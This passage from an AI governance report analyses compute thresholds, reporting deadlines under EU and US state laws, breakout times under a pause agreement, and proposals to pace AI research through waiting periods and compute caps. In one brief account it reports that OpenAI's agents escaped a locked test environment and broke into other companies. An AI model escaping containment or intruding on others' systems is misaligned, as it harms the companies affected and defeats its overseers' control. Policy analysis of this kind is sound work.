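| What starts the two weeks | Notice due for a 90-day run | Notice due for a nine-day run |
|---|---|---|
| The developer settles its plan 30 days before training | 16 days before the start | 16 days before the start |
| The developer makes its estimate on the first day of training | 76 days before the end | 5 days after the end |
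| The model reaches 10^25 FLOP | 67 days before the end | 6 days after the end |

The last row applies only if the developer did not know earlier that the model would reach the threshold. This is hard to believe for a run at ten times the threshold, but more plausible for one that ends up just above 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer who expected in good faith to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could end up over the threshold. The guidelines tell developers in this position to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

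A developer may also decide to extend an older model. Suppose it adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could do the added training in 17 hours (own calculation, ignoring the time spent waiting for answers). If the developer decided to do this just before starting, the notice could legally arrive almost two weeks after the training finished, unless "without delay" required it sooner.

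A developer that gives notice early can still go ahead with the run, because Article 52 contains no waiting period. The guidelines call for the compute estimate and an explanation of how it was calculated, but not for the dates of the run. An estimate based on chip usage would reveal the run's planned length, while one based on parameters and data would not.

The Commission may also lack the staff to respond within days. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, which would leave about one employee per model, before counting the models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

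A late notice matters less if the aim is to control a model's release. Several recent models came out three to five months after their newest training data, so a notice that arrived five days after a nine-day run would often still leave time for an evaluation before release. The notice would be too late to stop the training or prevent the developer from using the model internally.

The AI Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that keeps a model for its own use might argue that the rules do not apply to that model. The guidelines define a model's life broadly, as starting when its large pretraining run starts, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

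California's law covers a developer once it has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The developer does not have to announce the run. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Ten nine-day training runs would fit into three months.

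Deadlines for reporting incidents can also be longer than a short training run. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, unless it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident discovered on the first day of a nine-day run could go unreported until a week after the run ended. New York's 72-hour limit would leave almost six days to act before the run ended.

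Read literally, both state laws might not require a report on an unfinished model. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model with a planned total just above that threshold crosses it only at the very end of training. The laws cover a developer that intends to train such a model, but a half-trained checkpoint doesn't clearly meet the definition.

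New York requires a filing before development, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The filing lists the company, its owners and its contacts, and the company normally renews it every two years. It does not have to mention any particular training run.

Davis Polk puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. A company that filed only on the last day of training would owe about $90,000 for a 90-day run and $9,000 for a nine-day run (own calculation). Because the penalty grows with each day of noncompliance, developers who train faster would owe less.

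### Reasons to count total compute

Heim and Koessler's 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that total compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. The paper recommends using total compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take.

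The European Commission uses training compute because it considers a precise list of everything a general-purpose model should be able to do impossible to write. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission's guidelines still call it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and the Commission plans to keep looking for better measures.

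For a government worried about short runs, the main advantage of counting total compute is that the developer knows the total in advance. Test results are more closely related to danger, but they are available only once there is a model to test, which may be too late in a nine-day run.

California requires its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold based on total compute does well on the first two points but is weaker on verification, because regulators still depend on the developer's own figures, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found. A threshold based on computing rate is easier to verify, since inspectors can count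 the chips in a building.

### Better algorithms

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. One reason is that algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, matching a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. After three years, the equally capable model would be below both the Californian and the European thresholds, and training it on the same 32,000 H100s would take a little over three days instead of 90 (own calculation).

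A fixed threshold covers more and more models as developers spend more on compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528. The count includes only models publicly known to involve a new training run, and it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A regulator that assessed every version separately would have more models to assess than the projection counts.

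Raising the threshold would leave fewer models to check but miss more of the capable ones. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary "to reflect the state of the art". Under the guidelines, "high-impact" means matching the most advanced models of the time, not reaching a fixed level of ability.

A moving threshold makes sense if the greatest danger comes from new and poorly understood models, but less sense if the danger stays the same as models advance. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, includes expert-level help in making biological weapons. A model that can give such help doesn't become safer because many others can too. The state's annual review is nevertheless meant to keep the law focused on frontier models.

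### Later training and divided runs

All three current laws count the compute used to train a model after pretraining. But a small amount of this compute can make a large difference, so a model just below a threshold after pretraining may improve a great deal before reinforcement learning takes it over the threshold.

The European guidelines are the most detailed on what compute to count. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer can leave out tests and experiments that only inform its researchers, as well as the training of auxiliary models that score answers. These exclusions make compute easier to count, but two models with the same counted compute may have needed very different amounts of research.

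Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is a bigger gap. The guidelines count the compute used to generate private training examples, but not the compute that trained the larger model. A smaller model could therefore learn from a larger model trained with 10^26 FLOP while its own counted compute stays below 10^25 FLOP. An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, expressly covered models distilled from frontier models, but the final definition does not.

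Developers are less able to avoid these laws by splitting one run into several. Under the European guidelines, a developer that starts from existing parameters or merges several models has to include the compute that produced them. The Californian and New York laws count the compute used for later changes together with that of the original training run. So a developer can't avoid these laws by training for nine days, stopping, and continuing from the checkpoint a month later.

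How the law applies is less certain when one company continues training another's model. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The resulting model is above California's threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer partly by the compute that it "has used, or intends to use", so the second company could argue that it had used too little itself to qualify.

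### Combined triggers

Apart from distilled models, New York's earlier bill covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. At current rental prices, the example run costs $190 million and would qualify. But newly bought hardware would lose only about $80 million in value over the same run, so a cost test has to specify how to price chips a developer owns.

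A cost test also covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.35 each year, the rental cost of a 10^26 FLOP run will drop below $100 million in a little over two years (own calculation). Some models would then fall outside the law without any new legislation, even though they would be no less capable than before.

Under the final RAISE Act, the heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test. This protects small companies from paperwork, but it also exempts a new company with rich investors and no sales. Such a company could pay for a 10^26 FLOP run without filing the statement that New York requires before development. The test also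 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so it responds slowly to a company that could train a leading model in weeks.

Adding a rate threshold as an alternative to total compute is more promising, because each threshold makes up for the other's weakness. Fast runs can end before a regulator receives a notice based on total compute, but they need clusters large enough to report in advance under a rate threshold. The total-compute threshold would still cover slow runs, which stay below the rate threshold but last long enough for the regulator to receive a notice and act on it.

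To make the two fit together, a legislator could set the rate threshold at the smallest cluster that could finish a run before the regulator had time to respond:

number of H100s = total-compute threshold ÷ (operations per H100 per day × days needed)

Suppose a developer has two weeks from the start of training to send a notice and the regulator needs another two weeks to act. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives a cluster limit of about 103,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, almost the same as the limit in Executive Order 14110. For Europe's threshold of 10^25, it gives about 10,300 (own calculation). A regulator that expected higher utilisation would need a lower limit.

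Besides a one-time report of the cluster, the law would have to require notice before each large run on it, since its owner could use it for dozens of runs or for none. If the regulator needed time to test the plan or prepare inspections, the owner would have to wait before starting the run. The two-week notice that Europe already uses could still apply to smaller clusters. Sites that train a model together would have to count as one cluster, however far apart they are.

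## How fast a pause agreement could be broken

Today's laws mostly require developers to report large training runs. A pause agreement would forbid these runs, so member states would need to know how soon one of them could finish a forbidden model after breaking the agreement. This interval is called the breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control.

In nuclear agreements, breakout time usually means how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The American government expected the 2015 deal with Iran to lengthen that country's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the time between a group's first attempt to build superintelligence and its success. Superintelligence here means AI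 substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

AI can be compared to nuclear weapons because each depends on a scarce resource. *If you can't trust then verify* explains that tracking fissile material covers most of the nuclear risk, and that tracking chips could do the same for AI. Both resources also have peaceful uses. A country that already has partly enriched uranium is closer to a bomb, just as a developer with a half-trained model is closer to a finished one.

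However, physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, while nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms keep lowering the number. A bomb also uses up its uranium, whereas chips can train another model as soon as they finish one, and the owner can copy the result at almost no cost. Scher and colleagues also believe that a single failure would end an agreement on superintelligence, while the nuclear system has survived several, including North Korea's bomb.

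### The time available to stop a run

Other countries can stop a forbidden run only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < training time remaining when the breach starts

The time to act ends when the chips stop, not when a government gives the order.

A party with a million H100s, about two thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2, would finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 29 days at 40% utilisation. If detection took a week, other countries would have 22 days to decide and act before the run ended. A 10^26 FLOP run would take 2.9 days based on chip count alone, or about four to six days with communication limits included, so detection after a week would probably come too late (own calculation).

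These times cover only pretraining. Post-training would add to them (it added nine days for Olmo 3), but the party could save time by choosing its design and preparing its data before the breach.

A smaller permitted cluster lengthens the breakout time roughly in proportion, except where communication already slows the run (own calculation, at 40% utilisation):

| H100s available | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
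|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Under a day | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1 million | Under a day | 4 to 6 days | 29 days |

Starting from a partly trained model shortens the breakout time by the share of training already done. With a model legally trained to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the party with a million H100s would reach 10^27 in about 14 days. With a checkpoint 90% of the way there, it would need three days (own calculation). Leading developers will probably have unfinished runs when a pause begins, so an agreement has to settle what happens to their checkpoints, although inspectors could never be sure that a developer had deleted every copy.

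Better algorithms also shorten training. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the same million chips could match today's 10^27 FLOP model in less than ten days after one year of progress, and in four to six days after two (own calculation). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, thinks recent progress has been much faster than that. A single invention can also bring years' worth of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

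### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have proposed the most detailed draft of a pause agreement so far. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (May 2026) confirms that the main limits are on the size of training runs and clusters. Any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

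The table shows how long the largest unregistered cluster would take to reach each training limit. The third column uses this report's usual assumptions, and the last column uses those of Scher and colleagues, who allow for 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation (own calculation, except for the 7.3 days and two years).

| Training compute | Rule above this level | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% |
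|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. A government should still plan for the shorter times, because the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation and anyone breaking the agreement would use the fastest method available.

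The cluster limit therefore protects fairly well against training a new model from scratch, but much less well against improving an existing one. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers have released many of them for anyone to download. Adding 10^23 FLOP of training to one of these would take a small hidden cluster only months. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably.

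The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, well below current leading models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. MIRI chose a low limit because the dangerous level is unknown and algorithms will have improved by the time an agreement takes effect. Even so, it describes the limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the methods available when the pause begins.

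A low limit does not slow down a state that breaks the agreement openly. With a million H100s, the state would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. But a low limit means that the breach starts long before the model becomes dangerous, if MIRI is right about how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Other countries would have most of the 29 days the run needs to reach 10^27 FLOP in which to respond.

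Other proposals set the limit differently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft produced with Andrea Miotti, would ban AI systems above a worldwide cap. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model. A cluster at the 10^20 FLOP/s limit, about 100,000 H100s, would need 289 days to perform 10^27 operations at 40% utilisation, but a party that linked ten such clusters would need 29 days (own calculation). A party could also legally train a 10^27 FLOP model and use it as the starting point for a larger one.

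### From suspicion to action

Under MIRI's draft, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the coalition's Executive Council then orders an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. These steps can take six days, not counting the time it takes the council to deliberate and someone to stop the chips. A six-day delay would leave 23 days of a 29-day training run, but it would use up all of a run lasting four to six days (own calculation). The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. MIRI's draft halves that, and Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long.

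The council also decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly addresses this by letting any member state act alone on credible evidence of a serious violation. The state should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but in an emergency it could immediately resort to sabotage, seizure or military strikes.

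At declared sites, detection should be quick. Inspectors would be there continuously at first, so a state would have to expel or deceive them before starting a large run, and other states would have nearly all of the breakout time to decide and act. Whether they would act is less certain. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for using force are mostly attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. A government might well hesitate for more than 29 days before attacking data centres in the United States or China.

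### Ways to lengthen the breakout time

A safeguard lengthens the breakout time only if it still works after the inspectors have left. Otherwise, it may help detect a violation but won't slow the training run.

**Shutting chips down** mostly helps with detection. The draft requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, so any activity at such a site is suspicious. But the owner can switch them on again, probably within days. Destroying the chips is far more effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of today's AI and they think tracking can work. Destroying only nine tenths of the million chips would raise the breakout time for 10^27 FLOP from 29 days to 289 (own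 calculation).

**Dispersing chips** among many sites might slow a determined state's training run only a little, and it would give anyone trying to stop the run more sites to disable. The draft instead concentrates chips in fewer places, where other countries can watch and disable them more easily.

The country where the chips are located may matter more. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A's suggestion that the United States build new data centres in Mongolia and China build them in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's data centres without bloodshed. A kill switch could also let each side permanently disable the other's chips. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves mutual kill switches as an option, and they also mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A reliable kill switch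 would cut the time needed to act to almost nothing, but it would expose each country's hospitals, companies and armed forces to a rival's mistake or a hacker.

**Limiting connections** relies on the fact that training usually needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the model's text but not the corrections that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. The owner would have to refit the network before breaking out. If this took two weeks, the breakout time for 10^27 FLOP would rise from 29 days to 43 (own calculation, with an invented refit time). Inspectors would therefore have to track spare network equipment as well as chips.

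**Allowing only existing models to run** does little by itself to delay a violation, because the owner can use the same chips and cables for training again by loading different software. Combining this restriction with slow network links gives inspectors a clear rule to check and delays anyone who breaks it.

### Running models or training them

Much of the verification debate in 2026 is about whether an agreement should allow only inference or some training as well. An inference-only rule seems easier to check because inspectors can look for heavy traffic between chips, without needing to know how much compute each training run has used or what methods it relies on.

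It also protects secrets better. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must show the coalition's staff all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing and check that it uses only listed methods. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each extra measure of assurance can expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Its main example, a rule requiring the United States and China to declare large runs in advance, is much less intrusive than MIRI's proposal.

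The case for permitting some training is partly economic. Companies could keep building specialised models, and the draft allows for exceptions in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. Lui objects on similar grounds to putting most verification research into inference-only methods. Small monitored runs would also help inspectors, who could test the resulting models to find out whether algorithms were still improving despite the ban on research, and lower the limits if necessary.

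An inference-only rule may be harder to enforce than it looks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods notes that most chips used to run AI can also train it, so inspectors can't rely on an owner's claim that chips are used only for inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototype measures would probably not slow training much, though stronger ones might delay it by at least a year.

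Cankaya expects that checking only total training FLOP, or only the split between training and inference, will not be enough. His proposed system would record each pass of data through a model, along with the time and the hardware used. The same records could show whether a chip was training and whether it was running an approved model. A single system might therefore serve either kind of agreement, so choosing between them is less urgent for researchers than the debate suggests.

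*Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to be ready. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* thinks governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building a data centre that both sides trust. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies more on inspectors. It argues that they could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide by working alongside a company's staff, questioning them and examining the hardware. Inspections would be the more realistic plan if a pause had to start tomorrow, but they would detect a breach without slowing it.

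Permitting some training shortens the breakout time because the party may already have a partly trained model and has a cluster ready for training. With a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, the head start is trivial, since a legal model has used at most a thousandth of the compute needed for a 10^27 FLOP run. With a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it could have used half. The ready cluster matters more, so a sensible compromise would be to confine legal training to a few small clusters and slow the connections everywhere else. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in three days but would need eight years for a 10^27 FLOP run (own calculation).

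### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A pause on training does not by itself stop companies from buying chips, since they still have customers to serve. If a party's chip stock grew at the recent pace of the largest AI site, about 3.3-fold a year, a million H100s would become nearly 11 million in two years. The breakout time for 10^27 FLOP would fall from 29 days to about 11 after the first year and five after the second (own calculation, including the loss of efficiency in larger clusters). An agreement that was enforceable when governments signed it might therefore be unenforceable two years later.

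The same chips would be available if the pause ended legally. In five weeks, 11 million H100s could complete a run of 10^28 FLOP, ten times what a million could do in 29 days. Without a pause, training compute would have grown 25-fold in two years, at a rate of fivefold a year. The accumulated chips would allow an immediate 11-fold jump, leaving the largest runs about six months behind the old trend (own calculation, assuming runs of the same length and ignoring the loss of efficiency).

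This is an argument against a pause that limits only training, but it probably overstates the effect. Companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could not train new models, and they would have missed two years of experience with larger ones. That lack of experience would also be dangerous, because the first model after the pause could be a bigger jump in compute than developers had ever made at once.

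An agreement could also limit chip production. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council cap annual production at a level that replaces worn-out chips and allows modest growth for approved uses. The stated purpose is to prevent a stockpile that would help a country build superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement. The cap would have to apply to total computing capacity rather than the number of chips, because newer chips can each do more work. The draft also bans research on faster or more efficient AI chips.

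If the cap held the stock at a million H100s, the breakout time for 10^27 FLOP would stay at 29 days, as long as algorithms did not improve. If governments stopped chip production altogether and a fifth of the original chips wore out each year, the breakout time would rise to 48 days after two years (own calculation, assuming a five-year chip lifetime). Scher and colleagues consider a complete halt to production an alternative if inspectors can't track new chips, but it would gradually deprive users of AI services.

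Chip factories need stricter limits than chips because they can supply a country for many years. Under the draft, members can usually trade chips with each other, but a sale of chipmaking equipment needs the council's unanimous approval. Without that rule, a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea's departure from the nuclear treaty shows that such a clause may achieve little against a government that accepts the sanctions. A production cap works better in that case because the country leaves with fewer chips whether or not it gives notice.

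## Slowing a race with waiting periods and compute limits

Pacing lets development continue but delays the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability, whereas a pause agreement sets a limit that no developer may cross. In the second half of 2026, pacing gained support inside the companies it would slow down.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives. The signers asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but took no position on when to use them.

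A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. OpenAI paused training because of the incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company also endorsed the letter's aim in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The "prisoner's dilemma" in the Axios title is that every company might prefer a slower race, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the rest.

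### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He also feared that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

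In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation instead. Its most specific element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

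A waiting period partly solves the problem that short runs create for inspectors, because a two-week evaluation fits into the 90 days after training. But the finished model already exists by then, so someone could still steal or otherwise misuse it.

### Why money can't shorten a wait

Suppose a rule makes a developer wait 90 days before starting a 90-day training run. If the developer's computing capacity doubles every nine months, it grows 26% during the wait. The run then takes about 72 days, so the developer recovers 18 of the 90 days. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the run takes 55 days and the developer recovers 35 (own calculations, assuming no loss of efficiency on the larger cluster).

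A rich developer can recover more time by using extra chips. In the earlier rental example, shortening a 90-day run to 20 days cost about $100 million, and the 70 days saved would offset most of the wait. But money can't shorten the wait itself. The table shows how many generations of models a developer could complete in a year if each one had to help build the next (own calculation, assuming only training and waiting take time).

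| Training time per model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 days | 18 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 9 days | 41 | 16 | 3.7 |

With a 90-day wait, developers could train only four generations of models a year, even if training were instant. A wait therefore matters most when training is fast, which is also when inspections and reporting deadlines work worst. Developers would still have a reason to hurry, because finishing training a day sooner would let them use the model a day sooner.

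The real effect would be smaller than the table suggests because companies would keep working with their older models. Leading models' training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a model 90 days behind the newest was typically trained with about two thirds as much compute, and one 14 days behind with 94% as much (own calculation). A company would lose only the extra research the newer model could have done during the wait.

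The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A law limited to "significantly greater" capabilities would probably cause shorter delays, especially if companies improve their models in many small steps.

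Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. He assumes for the sake of argument that nobody makes any progress during the waits. If six more generations separate today's models from an uncontrollable one, a 14-day wait for each would then delay the uncontrollable model by 84 days. Lifland's more realistic model gives about a third of that delay.

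Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks does even less to slow progress. Lifland estimates from his modelling that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects that this is slightly too low. On the assumptions above, growing capacity and better algorithms would shorten a 90-day run by about 19 days if it started six weeks later (own calculation), but most of the gap between the length of the delay and its effect comes from the research that continues in the meantime. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work it allowed.

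### Disclosing and capping research compute

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly publish how they use their computing power and then shift some of it away from research that makes AI more capable.

For every job on its chips, a company would record who ran it, which chips it used and how long it ran. The company would convert its use of different chips to a common unit and classify the jobs. Work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training new models, and running existing models to help with either. An outside auditor would check the published totals.

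In the proposal's illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. After the shift, capabilities research gets 19%, customers get 51%, and safety research and misuse detection each rise from 4% to 11%. The rest is mostly idle.

Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks describing about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classified as something other than capabilities research. They think thorough audits could keep the error to around 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. Nobody has tested this at a large AI company yet, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

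The length of the reporting period matters because training can be fast. A company with a million H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 29 days, using 8% of its yearly compute. A 15% cap measured over a year would allow that run at full speed. If the cap applied to every two-week period, the company could use an average of only 150,000 chips, and the same run would take over six months even if all other capabilities research stopped (own calculation).

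### How a 15% cap could buy a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by about a year. Such an estimate depends on how far the cap cuts research compute, how much that cut slows research, and how fast the company's total compute grows. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, experiments, automated researchers and final training runs all use research compute, so cutting it slows all three.

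Gan's square-root rule, under which quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, is enough to explain why the delay is close to a year. Lowering research's share of compute from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, so the pace immediately falls by about half, then recovers as the company adds chips. If total compute doubles every nine months, the transition takes 29 months instead of 18, a delay of 11 months. With Gan's assumption of a six-month doubling time, the delay is nine months (own calculations).

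The growth of compute also sets an upper limit on the delay:

longest possible delay = doubling time × log₂(old share ÷ new share)

With a nine-month doubling time, this gives 19 months. By then the company has 4.3 times as many chips, so 15% of them provide as much research compute as 64% did at the start. Research then goes at least as fast as it would have gone at the start without the cap. The 19-month limit holds however strongly research depends on compute (own calculation, assuming that the cap doesn't change how fast compute grows).

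A fixed percentage cap therefore delays progress only once, and a regulator that wanted a longer slowdown would have to keep lowering the cap. If capped companies earned more from customers and used the money to double their compute every six months instead of nine, the delay would fall from 19 months to less than 13. Auditing errors could also shorten it. If the 6% error means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, and the delay would be about 14 months (own calculations).

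An earlier, stricter proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), suggested that companies might have to devote 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish. With 5% left for everything else, the formula gives a limit of 33 months (own calculation). Auditors would not have to decide which of the published projects really concern safety, since a company has little reason to make advances that its rivals can read about. As an alternative, the proposal suggested that companies do AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Such a model would typically have used 30% as much training compute as the newest one (own calculation).

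Larsen and Dean do not think one year is enough. They want to use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement.

### What each limit would change

| Limit on | What it slows | What outsiders must verify | Where effort would shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP per model | Growth of the largest models | Training records, and the absence of hidden runs | Better algorithms and smaller models |
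| Computing rate | The fastest runs | Which chips work together | Longer runs and more efficient software |
| Research share | Experiments and training | All the company's chips and the purpose of each job | Customers, and buying more chips |
| Release date | Customers' access | The date of release | Internal use of unreleased models |
| First use in AI research | AI's help in building its successors | Which model each research job uses | Older models, human researchers and faster training |

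A limit on total FLOP lets a developer train a permitted model as quickly as it can afford to. A limit on computing rate restricts training speed, but a developer can still train a model of any size if it waits long enough. Neither limit necessarily slows the research that makes later models better.

If a rule delays only training runs, better methods pile up unused, and progress may jump when the runs resume. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang". Other countries could also steal those methods in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if developers can largely catch up once the limit suddenly ends or someone evades it. A regulator can therefore reduce the danger of a jump by relaxing a limit gradually.

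Release dates are the easiest of these to check, because releases are public. But a rule about releases does not prevent a company from using its best model internally, where it may speed up research the most. Holding a model back also stops rivals from copying its behaviour by training on its answers.

A wait before research use is much harder to check. Lifland explains that auditors have to know that none of the company's internal jobs run the restricted model, and that the company is not getting research help from a model it has released to customers or from another company's new model. Checking this requires nearly the same records of chips and jobs as checking a cap on the research share, so companies could start keeping those records before governments choose between the wait and the cap.

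Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, as AI does more of the research. Combining them makes sense because growing compute gradually weakens a fixed cap but not a waiting period.

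Amodei would rather block models that reach a given level of capability without matching progress on safety. Parekh explains that he prefers this to a compute limit because it rewards companies for making their models safer. But someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is ready for that. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) recommends preparing compute limits, safety requirements and limits on the rate of progress, and using them in sequence. Leicht finds compute limits easy to measure and agree on, but fairly easy to game.

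### Rivals abroad

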